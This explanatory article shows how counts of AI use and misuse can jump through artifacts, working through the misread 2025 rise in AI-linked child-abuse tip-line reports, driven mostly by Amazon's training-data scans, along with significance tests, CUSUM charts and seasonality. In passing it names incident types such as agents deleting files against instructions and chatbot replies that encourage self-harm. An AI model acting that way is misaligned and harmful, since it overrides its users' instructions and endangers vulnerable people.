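# How to explain sudden jumps in AI usage and misuse figures before acting on them

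## How does an event become a number in a report on AI?

Statistics on artificial intelligence (AI) measure how many people use AI systems, how often people misuse them and how often the systems cause harm. These figures can double or rise tenfold within months. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025; Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many. A rise like that may mean that more people are trying to misuse Claude. It may also be an *artifact*, a change caused by how the figure is produced, with no matching change in the world. Often a rise is partly real and partly an artifact.

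The figures come in several kinds. Surveys ask a sample of people whether and how they use AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. Company usage data count activity on the company's own service, such as the roughly 850 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the end of 2025. Counts of flagged content and banned accounts record what a company's detection tools found and what its staff did about it.

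Tip lines collect reports from companies and the public. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Incident databases gather accounts of AI-related harm, mostly from the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, and the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

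### From exposure to publication

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write scam messages. Six steps lie between that act and a published number, and different people control them.

The first is *exposure*, the amount of activity in which events could occur, measured in users, conversations, or runs of an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). Companies influence exposure through prices and releases, and the public decides the rest. An *event* is one occurrence in the world that a figure should count, such as a fraud attempt or an agent deleting files against instructions. In the fraud case, control is shared between the fraudster and the developer, whose safeguards may make the chatbot refuse. Events divided by exposure give the *event rate*, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

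An event enters the statistics only after somebody detects it. A company chooses the detector on its own service, and that choice can greatly affect the count. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of true events that it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. A new tool can change both overnight. An earlier Anthropic report described only hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. A later report also described classifiers, programs that can flag even images nobody has catalogued. The number of flags still does not give the *prevalence*, the share of all items that are true events. The best way to estimate prevalence is to check a random sample.

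Victims, journalists and courts have to detect events that happen away from the company's servers, and they must also recognize that AI played a part. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about the harm. The operator eventually replaces the system, and no one ever identifies the pattern.

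Next, whoever detected the event has to report it. The *reporting rate* is the share of detected events that someone reports to the body that counts them, and it varies widely between fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Mengesha and colleagues say that public AI databases capture only a fraction of harms. The law does little to increase reporting. California's reporting rule, for example, applies only to a handful of leading developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events.

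The recipient of a report records it, and must make hard decisions about whether it fits the definition, whether it is new, and how many entries it should become. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could reasonably enter one incident or one for every family. Tip lines also have a problem with repeats. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or the same image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases, cautions that its counts are of reported incidents, "not of distinct sociotechnical failures", and the same caution applies to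 most such collections.

An entry can also have three different dates. The *event date* is when something happened, the *discovery date* is when somebody found it, and the *entry date* is when it was added to the record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. A chart by entry date could therefore show a surge nearly half a year after the incidents behind it. Public-health agencies face the same problem, and *Chapter 20* of a surveillance manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends plotting cases by the date when symptoms began.

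In the last step, the publisher chooses the period, heading and comparison. A change at this step can create a *series break*, a point after which a figure is no longer comparable with its earlier values because a definition or method changed. Anthropic's 2025 page listed violations of its Usage Policy as the ground for acting against an account. The 2026 page added violations of its terms of service and Supported Region Policy. The longer list is a reason to ask about a series break, but it may only spell out an existing practice.

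Self-driving cars offer a rare test of how closely incident counts track real events, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199. Some mismatch is expected, because California's records include minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that rarely make the news. But the database gave almost no indication of whether crashes were rising or falling.

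### Why the causes multiply

The chain can be written as a simple identity:

recorded count = (exposure × event rate × share detected × share reported) + false positives + duplicates

The share detected is the detector's sensitivity, or its human equivalent, and the share reported is the reporting rate. Leave false positives and duplicates aside for a moment. Dividing one year's count by the previous year's then gives:

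growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in event rate × growth in share detected × growth in share reported

In an invented example, a chatbot company counts fraud attempts and reports them to a tip line. From one year to the next, its service grows, it installs a better detector, and its staff forward more of what the detector finds. The share of its conversations that involve fraudsters stays the same.

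| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Event rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Events | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Share detected | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Share reported | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Recorded count | 400 | 1,200 | 3 |

The count triples while the event rate stays constant. The three increases of 50%, 60% and 25% are each modest, but they multiply, so the count rises by 200% rather than the 135% their sum would suggest. This is why people who look for a single cause of a jump often don't find one.

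Part of the tripling is real, though. There were 1,000 more fraud attempts in the second year, even though the event rate was flat. Only the doubling that comes from detection and reporting (1.6 × 1.25) doesn't reflect an increase in fraud attempts. Whether the growth in exposure matters depends on the question. Somebody planning victim support needs the number of events, while somebody judging whether the chatbot has become less safe needs the rate.

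The same arithmetic applies when the totals include false positives and duplicates. If the tip line also received 100 duplicates in each year, the totals would be 500 and 1,300, and the apparent growth would shrink to a factor of 2.6. If duplicates appeared only in the second year, they would exaggerate the growth.

The identity also limits how much of a jump an artifact can explain, because the share of events captured cannot exceed 100%. If a system already captures 91% of events, as with the aircraft collisions, better reporting can raise the count by at most a tenth. The share is much lower for shigellosis, a bowel infection. An appendix to CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of the agency's training course in epidemiology, follows 100 infected people through the US reporting system of the 1970s. Of these, 76 had symptoms, 28 saw a doctor, 9 had a culture taken, 7 tested positive and 6 appeared in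 the health department's records. Better reporting alone could have raised that count sixteenfold. Most AI incident series are probably closer to shigellosis than to aircraft collisions, so a tenfold jump in one is weak evidence that incidents increased.

The factors are also linked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of AI incidents with AI usage, points out that public attention to AI tends to bring more incident reports as usage grows, so the two rise together even if usage causes no additional harm. A sudden drop deserves as much suspicion as a sudden rise, because reports can fall when attention fades. CDC's appendix gives the example of the US epidemic of toxic shock syndrome linked to tampons, where reported cases fell faster than actual cases after the publicity of 1981 had waned.

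An analyst who has estimates of the other factors in the identity can solve for the event rate. Mengesha and colleagues did a version of this for US chatbot conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated exposure at about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They defined events as conversations in which the chatbot's replies encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while events grew about 1.7 times, so the event rate fell by more than 40%. A reader who saw only the event totals would have concluded that chatbots were becoming riskier per use.

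The inputs to that calculation are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every chatbot in both years, so their method could not detect any change in how often users raise the subject. When they allowed for the harm estimates being off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, their model gave a 59% weight to growing exposure with a falling event rate, 10% to a rising event rate, and the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable".

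### The check that epidemiologists make first

Field epidemiologists, who investigate disease outbreaks on site, have a routine for this problem. CDC's *Lesson 6* sets out an investigation in thirteen steps. Investigators first prepare for field work, then establish that an outbreak exists, and don't develop hypotheses about its cause until the seventh step.

An outbreak means more cases than expected in a given area or group over a given period, so investigators start by comparing the count with those from previous weeks or the same season in earlier years. Even when the count is clearly higher than expected, CDC tells them to ask whether reporting procedures or the case definition (the criteria for who counts as having the disease) changed, whether publicity made people more alert, and whether diagnosis improved. One newly arrived doctor who reports cases more diligently can produce an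 apparent outbreak. In a college town or a resort, the population may have grown suddenly.

CDC's *Lesson 5* includes two charts of US disease reports, each with a sharp spike, and readers can't tell from the curves alone which spike reflects a real increase in disease. The spike in salmonella infections was a real outbreak, which investigators traced to pasteurized milk, while the spike in AIDS reports came from a wider case definition in 1993.

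The same course counts population growth as an artifact, which makes sense for a health officer who thinks in rates. For AI figures, it is safer to keep exposure separate from artifacts, as the fraud example showed.

Public-health writers disagree about whether to act before confirming that an increase is real. *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance*, a review of the field, says analysts must decide whether a change is real before anyone considers acting. According to CDC, health officials usually treat an apparent increase as real, and respond to it, until someone proves otherwise. Sometimes nobody can determine how much of an increase is real. *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency* says reported cases may have risen after the emergency declaration partly because of more testing, broader definitions and more alert doctors.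 The analysis could not correct for these factors because consistent data on testing did not exist.

For AI figures, the chain suggests an order of questions. The first is whether chance or the season explains the jump, since they may account for all of it. The second is whether definitions changed, which a careful reading of two editions of the same report is often enough to settle. The event rate comes last because hardly anyone observes it directly. It is usually what remains after dividing out everything else.

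1. Is the jump larger than chance and the season would produce?
2. Did the survey question or the definition of an event change?
3. Did the detector change, or did someone search harder?
4. Did news coverage, editors' decisions or new legal duties bring more events into the record?
5. Did exposure grow, or was there a *mix shift*, a change in the overall rate because the shares of different users or products changed?
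6. Does a higher event rate still remain, and does independent evidence support it?

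## How was the 2025 rise in AI-related child-abuse reports misread?

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page. In July 2025 the New York Times published a figure of 485,000 for the first half of that year, and the full-year total was 1.5 million.

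For about six months, journalists and senators treated the 485,000 reports as a count of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though most did not concern such material. Amazon had filed about 380,000 of them after scanning data it planned to use for training AI models, and it later said that none of those concerned AI-generated material. When Amazon's staff eventually reviewed the year's reports, they found that almost none concerned abuse material of any kind.

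### One checkbox with several meanings

Companies report to the CyberTipline on a standard form, which has a checkbox labeled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the label means that a file contains content "believed to be" AI-generated, but companies tick the box for very different reasons. The Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn lists several in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*: a user made an abuse image with AI, a user typed a prompt asking for one, a user tried to upload a known abuse image as part of a prompt, or the company found known abuse images in its training data. Companies can explain which they mean in an optional free-text field, but an automated system that files thousands of reports a day may well leave it empty.

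Pfefferkorn and her colleague Shelby Grossman had discussed this ambiguity with NCMEC's staff in February 2025, before the figure became news, as part of a study that drew on 52 interviews. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the study also found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically trying to determine whether it is AI-generated. The box is therefore unreliable in both directions, since some companies tick it for images made without AI and others leave it blank for images that AI did make.

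Companies fail to label many AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. The headline total of 1.5 million AI-related reports in one year therefore can't be a count of files that companies labeled as AI-generated.

New legislation could make the box even vaguer. The version of the STOP CSAM Act that senators introduced in 2025 would require companies to indicate whether any software had created or altered an image. Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) that this would seem to cover even a photograph of real abuse that somebody had only brightened. If companies met the requirement by ticking the existing box, the AI-related total would jump again.

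### What Amazon's scanner reported

Developers train AI models on huge collections of material from the public web, some of which is illegal. Before training, Amazon used hash matching to check billions of items against a database of known abuse images of real victims. Such a scan provides very little evidence of how many new images people are making with AI.

Amazon also set the scanner to accept loose matches. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, knowing it would produce a high percentage of false positives. Amazon removed whatever the scanner flagged and reported it to NCMEC through a separate account called Amazon AI Services.

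These reports contained almost no information. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they included neither the flagged file nor its digital fingerprint, so NCMEC's staff could not check a match or trace where an image came from. Amazon defended itself in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, saying that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the channel in 2024. Amazon also said that it kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its more useful ones.

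Amazon (2026) gave the results of its later human review in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Of the 1,098,047 reports from its training-data scans in 2025, 4,376 concerned confirmed CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives. If the same proportion held for the 380,000 reports in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of those were genuine.

Even the genuine reports were false positives as a measure of how often people make abuse images with AI, because they concerned photographs of real victims that had ended up in a web dataset. False positives made up most of the count, with Amazon's retracted reports alone accounting for almost three quarters of NCMEC's total for 2025.

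### From a news story to a Senate bill

The New York Times story, which also ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), described the 485,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM. But its breakdown by company gave good reasons to doubt that description. Amazon had filed 380,000 reports and OpenAI 75,000, while Stability AI, the company behind the popular image generator Stable Diffusion, had filed fewer than 30. John Shehan, an NCMEC official, explained that the companies with the most reports were typically the ones that searched most actively. Such a ranking reflects how companies search and report at least as much as what their users do.

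The Times published a correction a day later. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the Times now said that the total included attempts to create material as well as AI-generated material. This was still wrong about most of the reports, because scanning training data involves no attempt to create anything. Other outlets had meanwhile picked up the original version, including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*.

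Less than two weeks later, on July 22, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act. To support the bill, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a press release from Cornyn's office, cited the figure of "nearly half a million incidents" in six months as evidence that AI-generated material had spread at an alarming rate.

The bill would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM and report what they find. Amazon was already doing this, and its screening had produced most of the half million reports. If the bill had worked as intended, the number its sponsors cited as a reason for alarm would probably have gone up.

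Screening may still be a good idea. The press release also mentions Stanford research that found more than 3,000 likely CSAM entries in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many leading image generators. That finding supports the bill much better than the 485,000 figure does. But abuse images in training data and a surge in newly generated images are different problems with different remedies.

In September, NCMEC published its own half-year figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The post didn't mention training data. Shehan said that this and the post's other statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

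In her December testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, NCMEC's Lauren Coffren (2025) said the increase was "partially attributable" to a small handful of AI companies that had begun screening for known CSAM. But a footnote treated the volume of these detections as a sign of how many offenders use AI to exploit children. That doesn't follow, because an old abuse image in a web dataset is evidence that somebody once put it online, not that anybody used AI.

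The testimony also gave the rise as 6,343%. That is the correct increase from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, but the only comparison figure in the same sentence is the 67,000 reports from all of 2024. The figure for the first half of 2025 is 557% higher than that.

The explanation came out in January 2026, when Bloomberg published an investigation that The Star also ran, as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon's spokesperson said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that about 99.97% came from scanning training data. Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, asking it to correct the public record and redesign the form.

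NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year upgrade that would allow clearer reporting. It added that companies decide what to put in their reports, so a better form would not help if a company chose to give no detail. It also said it learned about the false positives only the week before. Pfefferkorn blamed both Amazon and NCMEC, which seems fair. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences in 2024. NCMEC already knew that the checkbox was ambiguous and that one company's reports had grown from an average of 84 a day to more than 2,000.

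The error continued to circulate after it was corrected. On January 30, MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*, an article about Amazon's training data, still called the 485,000 reports AI-generated. Grassley repeated the 440,419 figure in a letter that asked NCMEC for records by March 16, 2026.

### Taking Amazon out of the totals

A simple way to examine a jump like this is to split the total by reporter and see who accounts for the growth. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the 1.5 million in 2025 leaves 400,000, about six times the 67,000 in 2024, but this comparison removes Amazon from only one of the two years.

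Amazon had started scanning before 2025. According to its transparency report for 2024, it detected and reported 30,744 pieces of content while checking training datasets and the models it hosts for customers. Pfefferkorn gives nearly the same number, 30,759, for all reports from the Amazon AI Services account that year. The table is based on the assumption that NCMEC counted all of these reports as AI-related, as it did in 2025.

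| | 2024 | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related reports | 67,000 | 485,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Amazon AI Services | 31,000 | 380,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Everyone else | 36,000 | 105,000 | 400,000 |
| Amazon's share | 46% | 78% | 73% |

Total reports grew about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025. Amazon filed most of the added reports, but reports from everyone else still grew about 11-fold, and that growth was speeding up. Everyone else filed about 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025 and nearly three times as many in the second half.

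Earlier claims of a surge need the same adjustment. Fox News' *Sextortion scams against teen boys skyrocket after COVID, watchdog says* reported that FBI Director Kash Patel cited a 1,325% increase in generative AI "leading to sextortion and child sexual abuse". That figure is the rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC from 2023 to 2024. If nearly half of the 2024 reports came from Amazon's scanner, the rise in reports from other sources was closer to 670%.

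OpenAI filed about 75,000 of the 105,000 reports that remain for the first half of 2025, and everyone else filed about 30,000. The remaining total therefore also depends heavily on one company and on how many people use its products.

Those half-year figures are uncertain, though. NCMEC's own total of 440,419 is about 45,000 lower than the one in the Times, and even lower than the 455,000 reports from Amazon and OpenAI combined. The companies' numbers and NCMEC's total must therefore come from different counts, perhaps because NCMEC did not class every report from both companies as AI-related. Subtracting Amazon's reports from NCMEC's total leaves only about 60,000, which is still almost nine times the 6,835 that NCMEC received from all reporters in the first half of 2024.

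### How much of the rise remains?

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that "there never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM" and that there were very few reports of AI-generated material. She relied partly on Fallon McNulty, the CyberTipline's executive director, who had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes".

Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the total at 1.5 million reports, of which Amazon filed 1.1 million. It is hard to call the other 400,000 really small, but McNulty may have meant only reports about training data. Bloomberg also quoted an NCMEC official saying that Amazon's peers had made just "a handful" of those reports. NCMEC's breakdown puts them at a little over 12,000, about 1% of Amazon's number.

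| What the 2025 reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
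| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| In no published category | about 70,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* uses a different headline number, more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That number is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000.

The largest of the three makes up four fifths of the sum and has the least clear definition. On one page NCMEC describes these users as using AI "to engage or alter" a CSAM file, and on another as using it to "alter or manipulate" one. Giving an abuse image to an AI tool is grave either way, but without a text prompt, the report may not show what the user wanted the tool to do. The number of reports about making or possessing AI-generated material, including attempts, could be 37,000 or 182,000, depending on how one interprets these cases.

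The published categories add up to about 330,000 reports, which leaves some 70,000 of the 400,000 unexplained. Rounding could account for a few thousand. Others might have come from the public, though this is a guess. NCMEC includes public reports in the total, but most of the categories describe what companies see on their own services. If all of these 70,000 reports and all of the 133,000 unclear ones involved AI-generated material, the number of reports involving such material would rise from 7,000 to 210,000.

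Pfefferkorn and NCMEC were also describing different things. Pfefferkorn was writing about AI-generated images, and the 7,000 is consistent with the claim that companies report few of them. NCMEC was counting every report with any link to AI, and that number did rise steeply even without Amazon's reports.

Bloomberg's finding removed the main evidence for a surge in AI-generated images, but it does not prove the claim that there "never was a massive increase". NCMEC has given no comparable breakdown for 2024, so the 7,000 could be a large increase or a decrease.

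Better evidence on that question comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose staff assess suspected abuse material themselves. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 3,443 AI-generated videos for 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Neither Amazon's reports nor NCMEC's checkbox affected this count. It does depend on where the IWF's analysts look, but a rise this large, at a time when video generators were improving quickly, is probably mostly real.

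*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, however, reports that only about 1% of the still abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025 were AI-generated (4,586 of 449,298). The July 2025 Times story reported the IWF's sound count of videos for the first half of the year alongside NCMEC's misleading figure of 485,000.

Nobody can yet say how much of the elevenfold rise in reports from everyone but Amazon is due to more offending. More people were using AI tools in 2025, and Coffren's testimony suggests that more than one company had begun screening for known material.

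The 2026 total could be misread in the opposite direction. In April 2026, Grassley opened an inquiry into the reporting practices of eight companies, including Amazon. NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon says it has substantially reduced its scanner's false positive rate. The 2026 total could therefore be a million lower than the 1.5 million published for 2025 without any fall in abuse, and somebody may well credit the drop to a new law or better safeguards. A fair comparison would use a 2025 baseline of about 400,000.

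## Is the jump larger than chance and the season would produce?

Chance can't explain the rise in NCMEC's reports from 67,000 to 1.5 million, but many AI series have much smaller counts. In the comparison with California's crash reports, the AI Incident Database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month. Suppose such a series goes from two incidents one month to four the next. If six incidents fall at random into two equal months, at least four land in the second month 34% of the time, so this doubling is almost no evidence of a real increase. The same check applies to the monthly loss-of-control counts discussed later.

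### How much counts scatter

If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, the monthly count follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a count of n typically varies by about √n. That is 10 (10%) for a count of 100, but 3 (a third) for a count of 9. Most counts fall within two standard deviations of the mean, so a series that averages 9 a month will usually vary between about 3 and 15 even when the underlying rate stays the same.

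When an analyst compares two counts, both of them scatter, and their variances add. For counts a and b from periods of equal length:

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

If the underlying rate is constant, z exceeds 2 in only about 2% of comparisons and exceeds 3 in about one in 700. A rise from 200 to 400 gives a z of 8.2, while a rise from 10 to 20, also a doubling, gives 1.8.

Real incidents are seldom independent, though. One leaked collection of images can lead to dozens of reports, and a company may submit a backlog all at once. The result is *overdispersion*, more scatter than independent random events would produce. If incidents always arrived in batches of four, 20 incidents would amount to only five independent events, and the variance would be four times the mean. This ratio of variance to mean is the dispersion factor, φ. The corrected comparison is:

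z = (b − a) / √(φ × (a + b))

An invented database has these monthly counts for its first year: 12, 23, 14, 34, 9, 20, 29, 8, 26, 32, 13 and 20. The mean is 20. The squared distances from 20 add up to 880, and dividing by 11 (one less than the number of months) gives a variance of 80. So φ is 80 / 20 = 4.

The next January had 36 incidents, 80% more than December. Using the corrected standard deviation of 8.9, that is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and about one month in 20 would be that high by chance. Comparing January with December alone gives even weaker evidence, a corrected z of 1.1. The uncorrected Poisson rule gives a standard deviation of 4.5, which would put January 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, a level expected by chance in less than one month in a thousand.

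In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) ran 21 detection methods on simulated weekly disease counts. Two were seasonal regressions, one that allowed for overdispersion and a Poisson version that did not. Both should have raised a false alarm in 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak. The one that allowed for overdispersion did so in 0.7% of those weeks, and the Poisson version in 3.3%.

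Twelve months of data give only a rough estimate of φ. Any trend or seasonal pattern in those months inflates the estimate, and the correction can then hide a real jump.

Overdispersion matters less for very large totals, but it still matters. If the 690,000 accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2025 were independent, chance would move that number by only about 830. But a single fraud ring can open a thousand accounts. If all the accounts came in clusters of that size, the scatter would be about 26,000, or 4%, which is still far too small to explain a sixteenfold rise.

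### Control charts and slow shifts

A *control chart*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, applies the same reasoning to every new month. The analyst picks a stable baseline period, draws a line at its mean and limits three standard deviations above and below, and investigates any point outside the limits. In the invented series, the upper limit is 20 + 3 × 8.9, or about 47, so January's 36 is within the limits. With uncorrected Poisson limits, the upper limit would be 33, and the analyst would have investigated both January and the previous April, which had 34 incidents.

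Shewhart's chart is good at catching large, sudden jumps. But if the mean rises by only one standard deviation, each new month has a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so an alarm takes 44 months on average. The textbook *Elements Of Applied Probability For Engineering, Mathematics And Systems Science* calls the chart "rather slow to react" to a shift, and says that the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, has gradually been replacing it. CUSUM adds up small excesses from month to month.

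JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the rule for detecting a rise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the distance of the new value from the baseline mean, in standard deviations. The analyst subtracts an allowance k to keep ordinary scatter from accumulating, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. A sum above a threshold h triggers an alarm. By default, JMP sets k to half the shift the analyst wants to detect. According to SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, an h of 4 catches small shifts sooner than an h of 5 but gives more false alarms.

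To look for a shift of one standard deviation in the invented series, an analyst would set k to 0.5 and h to 4. With the standard deviation rounded to 9 incidents, the allowance is 4.5 incidents and the threshold is 36. Each month, the analyst subtracts 24.5 (the mean plus the allowance) from the count and adds the result to the running sum. In the first year, the sum never rises above 9.5 and ends at zero.

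| Month | Incidents | Incidents minus 24.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 36 | +11.5 | 11.5 |
| February | 22 | −2.5 | 9.0 |
| March | 33 | +8.5 | 17.5 |
| April | 38 | +13.5 | 31.0 |
| May | 26 | +1.5 | 32.5 |
| June | 35 | +10.5 | 43.0 (alarm) |

No month comes close to Shewhart's limit of 47, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in June. The sum was last at zero in December, so the shift began in roughly January. January's 36 was weak evidence by itself, but together with the next five months it is fairly strong evidence that the database is recording more incidents than before, though it doesn't show why.

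### Percentages from tiny bases

The Internet Watch Foundation counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, a rise larger than chance would plausibly produce. Analysts often find many videos in one place, which makes the count more variable, but even if the variance inflation factor φ were 100, the corrected z would be 5.8.

The percentage rise is too uncertain to report to five digits, because the starting count was only 13 videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's January press release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), gave the rise as 26,362%. Its later *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gave it as 26,385%, after the 2025 count had gone up by three videos. By the Poisson rule, a count of 13 is compatible with an underlying average anywhere from about 7 to 22, so the rise could as well have been 15,500% or 49,000%. Half-year figures swing even more.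 The Japan Times reported 1,286 videos for the first half of 2025, up from two, which is a rise of 64,200%, more than twice the full-year percentage from far fewer videos.

Other counts from the same analysts grew much less. The table combines figures from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with a still-image count that the IWF published separately. The 2024 figures for still images and for the total come from subtracting the 2025 figures from a two-year total of 15,036.

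| AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | −34% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

A newspaper could truthfully report any of these four changes. Together, they suggest that offenders partly switched from images to videos, and the IWF's analysts say they have seen this too. The fall in still images didn't last. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

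None of this makes the material less serious. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into Category A, the most severe class in UK law, which includes rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. If analysts had found 1,000 AI videos in 2024 instead of 13, the rise would have been 244%, but the 2,233 Category A videos of 2025 would have been just as grave. A report on such a series should lead with the two counts and the severity, and can usually leave out the percentage rise.

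### School terms, weekends and holidays

AI use also follows the calendar, and school terms have the clearest effect. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports more than 460 million US messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year and more than 180 million a week in summer, a drop of roughly 60%.

The effect of school holidays on total usage is less certain. Futurism reported that ChatGPT usage fell from an average of 79.6 billion tokens a day in May 2025 to 36.7 billion in June (a token is about four characters of English text), and linked the drop to the end of the school year. TechRadar reported that usage was back at 78.3 billion on September 18, after schools reopened. But the data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) describes its users as more than five million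 developers. A few large apps switching to a competitor's model could cause the same drop.

School holidays alone could halve usage only if coursework made up at least half of it. On Claude, coursework was 19% of conversations in November 2025. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August may also have contributed to the September recovery. Students probably explain part of the summer dip on OpenRouter, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

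The year-end holidays caused a dip in visits to AI tools that some outlets misread. The traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*, said the winter break had pushed visits to all AI tools down to the level of August and September. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT traffic falls as Google’s Gemini gains ground, data shows* reported that ChatGPT's visits fell from about 203 million a day to 158 million by early January 2026, and presented the drop mainly as a loss to Gemini.

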